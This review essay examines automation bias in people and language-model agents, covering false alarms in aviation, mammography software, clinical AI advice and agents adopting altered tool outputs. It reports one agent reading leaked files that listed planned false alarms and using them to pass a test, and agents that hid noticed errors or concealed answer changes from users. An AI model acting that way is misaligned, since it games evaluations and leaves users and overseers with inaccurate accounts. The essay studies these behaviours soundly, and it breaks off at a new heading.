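No experiment seems to have shown a language model responding less to warnings because many earlier ones were false. The closest test is in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Agents worked through chains of twenty programming requests in one conversation, with each request building on the last. After every wrong submission, a simulated supervisor told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. After a correct submission, the supervisor sent the same message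 with a fixed probability between 10% and 50%.

At the 50% setting, the model GPT-5.6 received 701 false alarms and 57 real ones, so about 1 alarm in 13 was real, close to the proportion in the worked example. A person who matched probabilities would have ignored most of them. GPT-5.6 resubmitted its work unchanged after 2% of the false alarms, and GPT-6 Astra, with 1 real alarm in 15, did so after 0.6%. Neither model became clearly more likely to dismiss alarms as the false-alarm rate rose. The figures combine early and late alarms, which could hide a gradual change within a chain, but the models dismissed so few alarms that any such change would be small.

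These false alarms did much less damage than the reports in Kumar's experiment. Across all settings, the agents' changes left the work passing about 97% of the time and broke it less than 2% of the time. This was probably because the message named no particular fault, so it did not direct the agents to change something that was correct, and because the agents could run their code. The main harm was wasted effort. When the supervisor rejected half of all correct work, responses to false alarms took up about a third of all calls to the models. At that setting, GPT-5.6 completed 47% of chains, compared with 44% with no supervisor and 60% with a perfect one. Because the agents acted on every alarm, they also acted on the real ones.

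There is slight evidence that the models acted less well on real alarms when false alarms were more common. The two models combined repaired 40% of real faults when the supervisor rejected a tenth of correct submissions and 30% when it rejected half. With just over a hundred real alarms at each setting, that difference could easily be due to chance.

An accident in the same study shows that at least one of the models can dismiss an alarm when it has grounds to. In a first run, the researchers left files listing the planned false alarms where the agents could read them. GPT-5.6 opened at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of chains. It left its work unchanged after 11.3% of false alarms in that run, compared with 1.4% after the researchers hid the files. In first-run chains where it opened none of the files, the rate was 1.2%.

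Models can also learn from a partner's track record if they can remember it. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had models play a survival game in which checking a teammate's answer cost a coin and trusting a wrong one could be fatal. Four of six models checked a consistently reliable team 60–85% less than copies of themselves that remembered nothing between games. Checking rose again after a teammate failed. These changes in trust suggest that models could learn to discount an unreliable alarm, but the experiment did not involve alarms.

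Models, though, may check too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models a series of decisions about imperfect partners, with costs and probabilities from which the best choice could be calculated exactly. Six of the seven repeatedly bought tests that were not worth the price, and more than half of these purchases could not have improved any later decision. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios.

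Models can also dismiss too many alarms when their task is to sort real ones from false ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a model that reviewed alerts from a simulated computer security system, along with the events behind each alert. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, cutting them from 33 a day to about 3. But it also closed between a third and a half of the alerts for which it had evidence of a real attack, and the share of attacks that reached the human analysts fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

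## How people follow wrong advice and miss what the aid misses

Doctors who dismiss every drug alert lose any help the alerts could have given. People who accept an aid too readily can do worse than if they had ignored it. They may make errors of omission, such as missing a real engine fire because no warning appeared, and errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine because a display shows a fire.

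### A simulated flight with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making*, compared people doing a monitoring task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges and the map were always right.

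*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, gives enough figures to show where the aid helped and where it hurt. The aid prompted students correctly on 88 of the 100 events, gave no prompt on six and gave a wrong prompt on the other six. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. The unaided score for the wrong-prompt events comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.

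| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| No prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All events** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts, although reliable instruments on the same screen contradicted those prompts.

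Over the whole session, students with the aid did better than those without it by five events in a hundred. They gained about eleven on the events the aid announced correctly and lost about six on the others. According to the 1999 abstract, participants without the aid out-performed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

These figures suggest that the aid, which failed on 12% of events, would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about 20%. This estimate assumes that the students would have behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, and that missing and wrong prompts would have stayed equally common. In practice, the students would probably have grown warier, so the true threshold may be higher.

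Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system gave a false message of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The simulation had no comparison without the alert system, but the article also mentions a study by other researchers in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

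### What wrong advice costs in medicine

Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis at City University London reviewed 74 studies of how people use automated advice, most of them from health care and aviation. She and two colleagues published the review in 2012. Four of the studies compared clinicians given wrong advice by a computer with clinicians who worked without it. In three of them, clinicians read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and in the fourth, nurses checked drug orders. Clinicians made the wrong decision 54% of the time with the wrong advice and 42% without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%.

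That 26% is a relative increase, or about 12 extra wrong decisions per hundred, and it applies only when the advice is wrong. If the advice were wrong one time in ten, it would cause about 1.2 extra wrong decisions per hundred cases, and a 1.3-percentage-point gain in accuracy on the other 90% would offset them. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the pooling method treats readings by the same physician as independent, and one study contributed 360 ECG readings from only thirty physicians.

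Other studies in the review recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer system, which shows both gains and losses. In one by Friedman, doctors gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. In another, by Westbrook, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, but clinicians replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 7% of cases, so they lost nearly a quarter of their initially right answers. The system was still well worth using, because they also corrected about four in ten of their wrong answers.

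The harm an aid can do depends partly on how much of the task it takes over. Some aids only interpret information, others recommend an action, and others carry it out. Across eighteen experiments that compared such designs, people with more automation tended to do better while it worked, but worse after it broke down and they had to do the task themselves. Human-factors researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", since taller trees have farther to fall. Losses were most likely when an aid chose actions as well as interpreting information, though several of the experiments found no loss after a breakdown.

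There is some evidence of the same pattern when an aid gives wrong advice rather than breaking down. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. With either aid, pilots made better decisions than they did unaided when the information was right, and worse ones when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also made recommendations. Manzey and colleagues did not find this difference in their own experiment, where 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system. Students over-relied on the aid to a similar degree whether it only diagnosed faults or also recommended or carried out the repairs.

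### Why people go along with a faulty aid

Checking takes effort, and when an aid is usually right, most of that effort seems wasted. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, also with a simulated life-support system, in which the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Between 21% and 75% of participants acted on it. Most of them had not checked every reading needed to verify the diagnosis, while few participants who had checked them all made the mistake. People who had seen the aid fail during training also checked more. Comparing people who checked with people who didn't can't prove that checking prevents errors, because careful people may differ in other ways, but the effect of training suggests that experiencing failures helps.

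In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some participants followed the aid even after consulting the readings that contradicted it, so skipped checks do not explain every case. Some of these participants seemed to notice the contradiction and decide that the aid was right, while others seemed to look at the numbers without taking them in. Making people open the right display would do little for either group.

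People may also use an aid to free their attention for other tasks. In their 2009 review of why computer support sometimes makes decisions worse, Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that busy operators knowingly depend on an imperfect aid so that they can keep up with the rest of their work. On this view, missing a few faults may be reasonable if it lets operators do everything else better. Skitka's students showed little sign of this trade-off. Those with the aid were not significantly better at following the target with the joystick, and they rated the session as just as difficult as those without it did. This is fairly weak evidence, however, because a continuous joystick task may leave little room for improvement.

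On average, Skitka's students thought their aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so the most familiar explanation, that people trust machines too much, does not fully account for their errors. Trust still made some difference, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong prompts made fewer errors of both kinds. But a person can underestimate an aid's reliability and still follow it when better information is available.

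People do not always defer to a machine more than to another person. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants made decisions about teachers using numerical predictions. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, and civil servants in the third study were less likely to follow the algorithm. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

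Another possibility is that people treat the aid as a colleague who shares responsibility for the work. Psychologists have found that people often put in less effort in a group than alone, which is called social loafing. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and of commission (0.66). They were asked about this after the flights, though, so heavy reliance on the aid may have caused both their answers and their errors.

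If people make less effort because a computer shares the work, adding a second person may not help much. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, all using an aid that failed twelve times. Pairs made about as many errors as students working alone, though the second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, which may have reduced the benefit of having a second person. Telling students that they must verify every prompt made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students trained about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. They missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

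A conscientious judge who distrusts the aid can still make more errors of omission. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a screening clinic can recall only a limited number of women for further tests. If a program's marks lead a reader to recall some women she would otherwise have passed, she may compensate by recalling fewer women with faint, unmarked shadows. She may catch more cancers overall but miss some she would have caught without the program. The researchers found evidence of harm even among mammogram readers who said they distrusted the software.

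### Breast screening

The British film readers who missed more cancers with R2 ImageChecker were using a program labelled as not increasing the potential for missed lesions when used as directed. It came with the sensible instruction to study the films in the usual way before looking at the marks. But Alberdi and colleagues note that the program marked 73% of the healthy cases in their test set, and readers had to dismiss those marks.

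Povyakalo and colleagues re-analyzed the fifty-reader trial to find out which readers such a program helps. From the unaided readings, they measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's skill as sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The skill score is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes, and the fifty readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then fitted one statistical model to the aided readings and another to the unaided ones, and compared the two models' predicted chances of catching a cancer for each combination of skill and difficulty.

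This method showed a small gain for the less skilled readers on easier cancers and a larger loss for the most skilled on harder ones. The confidence intervals are wide relative to the effects, running from 0.3 to 2.8 points for the gain and from 3.4 to 25.7 for the loss. In 3,000 readings of cancer cases, the gain amounts to about 32 extra cancers caught and the loss to about 13 missed. The net gain is well under one percentage point, too small for the original trial to have detected.

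The program failed to mark most of the harder cancers correctly, which is probably why the most skilled readers lost more. A weaker reader would have missed many of these cancers anyway, but a better reader who took the absence of a mark as reassurance could miss one they would otherwise have caught. An aid's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular expert should use it.

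Studies of ordinary clinics found little benefit from this generation of software. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) compared American facilities before and after adopting the software with facilities that did not adopt it. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, while specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Because only about five in a thousand screened women had cancer, these changes mean about 30 more false alarms and at most 0.2 more cancers detected per thousand women. The biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Most of the harm in this study therefore came from unnecessary follow-up, and there was no sign that the software made radiologists miss more cancers.

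*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined more than 600,000 mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was nearly identical. Among 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, the odds of detecting a cancer when one was present were about half as high with the software. Comparing the same radiologists under both conditions removes fixed differences between them, but use of the software was not randomized, and the confidence interval ran from a very large reduction to almost none. The study gives good reason to doubt that the software helped, but weaker reason to think that it made radiologists miss cancers.

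More recent experiments show how strongly a specific wrong suggestion can sway a reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study by Dratsch and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which 27 radiologists rated fifty mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

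| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table has no column for readers without suggestions, and the difference between its columns is larger than the harm from wrong advice because correct suggestions also improved readers' scores. If the rates apply to the last forty mammograms, inexperienced readers got about 62% right overall and very experienced ones about 71%. The supposed AI was right on 70% of these, so the inexperienced readers would have done better by copying every suggestion. This does not show whether they did worse than they would have without the aid.

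AI support has done much better in recent screening trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave every examination a risk score. Usually one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with suspicious areas marked. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The false-positive rate was similar, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Results published in 2026 also showed no increase in *interval cancers*, which come to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without.

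Several differences probably explain why MASAI's results differed so much from those of the early studies. The newer software is much better at separating cancers from healthy tissue, so its scores and marks are more informative. The trial also used AI to decide which examinations needed a second reader, so the examinations with the highest risk got more human attention. Women entered the trial through ordinary screening, whereas Alberdi and colleagues deliberately chose a set of cancers that the program mostly missed. A radiologist in MASAI may still have overlooked a cancer because the AI gave it a low score, but the interval-cancer results suggest that any such losses were smaller than the gains.

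### Doctors and fact-checkers using language models

Advice from a language model is more persuasive than a mark on a film because it can include an explanation. So far, studies of doctors using these models have shown missed benefits more clearly than overall harm. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to diagnose cases using either conventional resources alone or those resources plus a language model. The physicians with the model did about as well as those without it, but worse than the model working alone.

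The Vaccaro meta-analysis found the same kind of shortfall when it compared human-AI pairs with the better partner working alone. The doctors in Goh's trial didn't become less accurate by using the model, but they gained little from it even though it was better at the task than they were. Telling them to be more sceptical of the model might have made that problem worse, though it could help in a trial where the advice is often wrong.

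*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, held in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using and evaluating AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the physicians who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of that difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

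The trial shows that training and voluntary use did not protect these physicians from bad advice. It does not show that they did worse than they would have alone, because every physician had access to the model's recommendations. Some of the 14-point difference may come from error-free advice raising the other group's scores. Errors in half of the recommendations are also far more than a doctor should expect from a good current model. A larger 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1 tested ways of prompting physicians to look harder at doubtful recommendations.

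One study suggests that wrong AI advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals made diagnoses with correct AI advice, wrong advice or none. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

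Doctors may copy less in ordinary clinical work than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's text or conclusions. But the result doesn't show what doctors would have done with wrong advice. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors, relying on it would have changed their notes very little.

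People checking news face a similar problem with less expertise. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed participants true and false political headlines, with or without fact checks written by an older version of ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but was much less reliable on the true ones. Its fact checks did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact checks by humans did.

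The average again hid harm in particular cases. Participants believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, an error of commission. They also believed false headlines more when the model's answer was uncertain, though such an answer should have left their belief about the same, or perhaps lowered it slightly. They may have taken the lack of a clear warning as mild reassurance, as with an unmarked film.

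Explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) asked eighty online workers to check factual claims. Some saw passages found by a search system, and others saw a language model's explanation of why a claim was true or false. People with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to accept explanations that were wrong. Retrieved passages take longer to read, but readers have to work out what they imply, which gives them a chance to notice that the evidence does not support the claim.

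## How language-model agents adopt wrong tool outputs

Language-model agents also accept wrong help. Researchers can measure this more cleanly in agents than in people because they can give the same agent the same question with a correct tool result, a wrong one or none, and the agent has no memory of earlier runs. In most of these experiments, agents often follow wrong results, even on questions they can answer without the tool. Whether tools make agents worse overall depends on how often the tools are wrong, and experimenters usually set that rate far higher than it would be in normal use.

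### Three tools with altered results

Yang and colleagues gave 14 models three tools and altered only the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer. In the search test, agents answered 418 factual questions and chose their own queries. Another model rewrote the search results so that a wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, fitted naturally into the text.

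In the sub-agent test, agents had to summarise papers and novels without seeing the originals. They received a five-sentence summary of each from a second model. One main claim in each summary was false, such as the claim that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on convolution instead of attention. In the code test, agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running programs. The returned numbers were off by anything from 1% to a factor of two, and half also had the wrong sign.

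| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents adopted less believable errors less often. When the altered search results gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd figures 36.9% of the time, which suggests that they are better at noticing an answer of the wrong type than one that is merely false. In arithmetic, agents passed on 56% of the wrong numbers that kept the right sign, but only 15% of those with the sign reversed.

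### Why the override rate is the better test

Agents may adopt wrong answers because they don't know the right ones, a possibility the override rate is meant to rule out. Agents adopted 60% of the wrong answers about facts that never change and 77% of those about fast-changing facts, which models are less likely to know. The override rates were almost the same, at 54% and 56%, so the extra adoption on fast-changing facts came mostly from questions the agents would have got wrong anyway. Agents also gave up answers they knew. All 14 models could say without help that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit, after reading the altered results.

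It can be reasonable for an agent to give up a correct answer when search results contradict it. Every result that addressed the question gave the same wrong answer, and so did any further search. Someone who remembers Laika but finds only Albert II might well doubt their memory. Arithmetic is a clearer case of over-reliance, because an agent can redo the calculation. Four GPT models solved 85–94% of the problems without the tool, but when the tool gave a wrong number, they repeated it on 49–60% of the problems they could solve.

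In a further test, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long stories using a sub-agent's report, and the override rate reached 91.9%. This is one of the study's most striking figures but also one of its weakest, because the agents had not read the stories. Without the report they were right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Agents would be sensible to give up such guesses in favour of a report from a sub-agent that had read the story.

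The experiments also don't show that agents would be better off without tools. Yang and colleagues also tested six of the models with correct results, and search raised these models' average accuracy from about 53% to 94%. When the results were altered, the models adopted the planted answer 75% of the time, so their accuracy was at most about 25%. On these figures, search would stop helping only if somewhere between 44% and 60% of questions returned wrong results of this kind. For arithmetic, which the models already do well without a tool, the threshold is between 14% and 35%. Few working tools are wrong that often, but the lower threshold for arithmetic shows that a tool has less room for error when the agent hardly needs it.

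Ordinary tool errors may also mislead agents less often than planted ones. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images using tools such as text recognition and object detection. They asked for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The agent's answer changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong in 9.9%, a net gain of about two percentage points per call. In a smaller sample where the agent had been right and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). That figure is rough, because it depends on another model's judgement of which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of labelling disagreed on 35% of the calls. It is still far below the override rates for planted errors, probably because many ordinary errors have little to do with the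 question.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Agents sometimes notice that a tool's result is wrong and pass it on anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind answers that adopted a wrong result. In the arithmetic test, one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave 355 such answers. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of them and contained the correct value in 259, but none of the 355 final answers warned the user. A larger Qwen model mentioned a conflict even more often and warned the user 7% of the time.

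The count of conflicts includes remarks about rounding and formatting, so not every one is a real doubt about the number. Two GPT models mentioned conflicts in only 4–14% of their arithmetic cases, but the researchers could read only summaries of those models' reasoning. Across all 14 models, about 4% of the answers that adopted wrong search or code results included a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer.

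In arithmetic, six models adopted a wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code tool, but 1.8% of the time when the user stated the same number in the question. The agents with the tool were also told to use it, so some may have reported what the program printed because that seemed to be the task. With search, agents adopted wrong answers about equally often from the tool and from the user.

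For three models, Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just after the first code result. The classifier could tell correct results from altered ones almost perfectly, so the internal activity contained the information needed to reject the wrong number. This doesn't show that the model was using that information.

Agents also tend to continue a task after seeing a problem. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should decline or query. When the reason to stop came up during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had already shown it to the agent. Models did worst when evidence conflicted, for example when a file was dated 2024 but an official register listed it as 2025. They handled both tasks correctly in only 28% of those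 pairs.

An agent's explanation may also hide that it changed its answer. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) had agents answer questions about medical scans and then gave them a false finding. One agent first described the diaphragm in an X-ray as normally curved. After reading a false statement attributed to a radiologist, it wrote that the curve was lost and cited the image as evidence. Someone reading only the second answer could not tell that the agent had first described the curve as normal.

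### An agent that copied a classifier

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, tested a tool that made its own ordinary errors. They trained a graph neural network, which classifies items partly by their links to other items, to sort research papers into 40 subjects using the citations between them. They gave this classifier as a tool to an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agent could read each paper's title and part of its abstract. Its final answer matched the classifier's 97.6–99.2% of the time, depending on the group of papers.

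The agent could make a separate call for a score that, according to its instructions, was higher when the classifier was more likely to be wrong. It could make up to six calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made exactly one. It usually took the label without checking the score. Its instructions told it to consult the tools before answering, but didn't require it to accept the label.

The table divides the papers by how many of their citation neighbours belong to the same subject.

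| Accuracy | Few | Some | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without tools | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Classifier alone | 30% | 44% | 71% |
| Agent with the classifier | 29% | 44% | 71% |
| Agent with neighbours' subject labels | 13% | 40% | 81% |
| Best of the three agents on each paper | 41% | 62% | 93% |
| *Oracle gap* | 12 points | 18 points | 22 points |

The *oracle gap* is how much better an imaginary perfect chooser does than the agent with the classifier. For each paper, the chooser picks a correct answer, if there is one, from those of the three agents (with no tools, with the classifier and with the neighbours' labels). The gap can't be negative, because the chooser can always pick the answer of the agent with the classifier. It shows how many of that agent's errors at least one of the other two agents avoided.

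Deference explains only part of the gap that Wang and Vemuri call the cost of deference. The agent with the classifier had no access to the neighbours' labels, and the perfect chooser also knows the right answers. Wang and Vemuri estimated that the best rule for choosing with four signals available at the time, such as the classifier's confidence, would recover no more than about a third of the gap.

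Copying the classifier raised the agent's accuracy in every group of papers, by 13 to 29 points compared with using no tool. The formula for an undiscerning judge predicts this gain when the aid is more accurate than the judge. Agents built on two other small models, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the classifier only 53% and 60% of the time. They were right on 32% and 36% of papers, while the classifier alone was right on 49%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can fail to exercise judgement, but not that the tool made them worse.

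### A smaller benefit or a real reversal?

*Don't Blindly Trust It* compares an agent whose searches return misleading evidence with the same agent when its searches return the right evidence or nothing useful. The agent has the same instructions, actions and eight-step limit in all three cases. Keeping the search function in the case without useful evidence matters, because an agent that can't search would be doing a different task.

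| Task and model | Right evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Scores on the multi-step questions measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the correct one, and the other scores are percentages correct. Misleading evidence reduced Qwen's score on the multi-step questions from 44.8 to 4.7, much lower than it would have scored with no evidence at all. If the score had fallen only to 30, the tool would have been less useful but still worth having. GPT-4o, the oldest model here, could lose the most from misleading evidence because it could answer many of the questions from memory.

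Adoption of wrong answers probably explains only part of the reversal. In the question-answering test, the misleading evidence consisted of paragraphs from other pages, without a planted answer to copy. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, so it seems to have often kept searching until it ran out. The fact-checking score of 11% is also lower than an agent would get by guessing among the few possible verdicts, which is hard to explain unless the agent often gave no verdict or reported that it lacked evidence. An agent that keeps searching for useful evidence it will never find can fail to give an answer it already knew.

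A single bad result did much less harm than a tool that kept failing in the same way. When only Qwen's first search was misleading and later ones worked normally, its score recovered to 39.1, well above its score with no evidence. When every search led to pages that were on topic but lacked the answer, it scored 9.5. Runs in which Qwen expressed more uncertainty at the first step were more likely to fail, so hedging did not protect it.

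### Do more capable models defer less?

Wang and Vemuri found that larger models deferred more to the tool. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), could barely operate it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model agreed with the classifier 60% of the time, the 3-billion model 97% and the 7-billion model 98%. Yang and colleagues, who tested mostly larger models, found that the bigger models in a family generally adopted fewer wrong results. In the search test, for example, adoption fell from 83% for GPT-5.4-nano to 72% for GPT-5.4-mini.

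The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Nearly all of the rise in the Qwen2.5 models came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the 1.5-billion model's departures from the classifier left it 12 to 28 points less accurate than the classifier alone. This reflects a failure to use the tool properly more than scepticism. Copying the classifier was also usually right, because it had better information than any of the Qwen2.5 agents, whereas the tools in the other study were wrong by design. A larger model has more knowledge, which gives it better grounds for rejecting a wrong result.

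Size didn't help everywhere. In arithmetic, the larger of two open models from OpenAI adopted 58% of wrong results and the smaller one 55%. Reasoning before answering helped more consistently. Yang and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning, and found that it lowered adoption of plausible wrong results for all three tools. In search, the drop was about 18 points at both sizes. They also gave 90 of the search questions to four leading models: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two versions of Claude (Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5). These models adopted about half of the wrong answers and had override rates of 33–40%. They did better than most of the 14 models in the main test but still lost many right answers.

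An experiment with medical scans suggests that a model can look robust to bad tools without being good at recognising bad information. Roy and colleagues tested four Claude models on twenty yes-or-no questions about the scans. After each model had answered from the image alone, a tool returned a false finding. The oldest model, Haiku 4.5, gave up 83% of its right answers, while the newest, Opus 5, gave up 1 of 13. But Opus 5 also gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false in 16 of 18 cases, so it was mostly ignoring the tool. When the same false finding appeared in the user's message, attributed to a radiologist and without a tool call, Opus 5 gave up 10 of its 13 right answers. The sample is tiny, and the experiment can't show whether Opus 5 trusts radiologists in particular or tends to believe whatever appears in the user's message.

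### Ignoring a correct result

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured how often agents ignore their tools by giving 19 models 750 questions that needed a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. Soni counted the tool's answer as correct but chose answers that differed from what a model would probably remember, such as an unexpected share price, so an agent that relied on its memory got the question wrong.

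Most models rarely called the tool and then failed to use its result. The share of questions on which this happened ranged from 0.67% to 30.43%, with a median of about 3%, and only the two Llama 3.1 models exceeded 6%. The rate fell with size in both families that Soni compared, from 30% to 11% in Llama 3.1 and from 5% to 2% in Qwen2.5. Models ignored results most often in finance, where they may have memorized plausible but outdated figures. Much more often, models didn't call the tool at all, which happened on 12% to 29% of the questions.

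In both Soni's test and the one by Yang and colleagues, a tool returns something that conflicts with what the model would otherwise say, but the tool is right in Soni's test and wrong in Yang's. An agent that copied every result would do perfectly on Soni's questions and as badly as possible on Yang's altered searches, and an agent that trusted only its memory would do the reverse. Rarely ignoring correct results is therefore not evidence of good judgement. GPT-5.4-mini ignored 5% of the correct results in Soni's test and adopted 72% of the wrong search results in Yang's. The tasks are too different to combine these figures exactly, but they look much more like the result of a general habit of following tools than of an ability to tell good results from bad.

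### How far the comparison with people goes

Agents and people make similar errors of commission, in which they follow an aid's wrong advice, though the causes may differ. The students in Skitka's study followed 65% of their aid's wrong prompts even though reliable gauges contradicted the prompts. Agents likewise adopt wrong sums from tools when they could have worked out the right ones themselves.

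The usual explanation for why people accept wrong outputs from automated aids is how they divide their attention between tasks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that explained both complacency and automation bias this way. The explanation superficially fits the agent that read the classifier's label and skipped the warning score. It fits the arithmetic results poorly, because those agents had no competing task and nearly every model ran more code after wrong results than after right ones. They more closely resemble the participants in Manzey's experiments who looked at the readings that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

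The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people may also follow wrong advice because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. A similar belief could explain why agents trusted a wrong sum from a code tool but not the same sum from a user, since programs are normally better at arithmetic than people are. But people usually form such expectations by working with a machine, and most of these agents had no memory of each tool's past performance, so any trust they showed must have come from their training or their instructions. None of these experiments tests whether agents make less effort because they feel the tool shares the responsibility, and there is little reason to assume they do.

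### From answering questions to judging work

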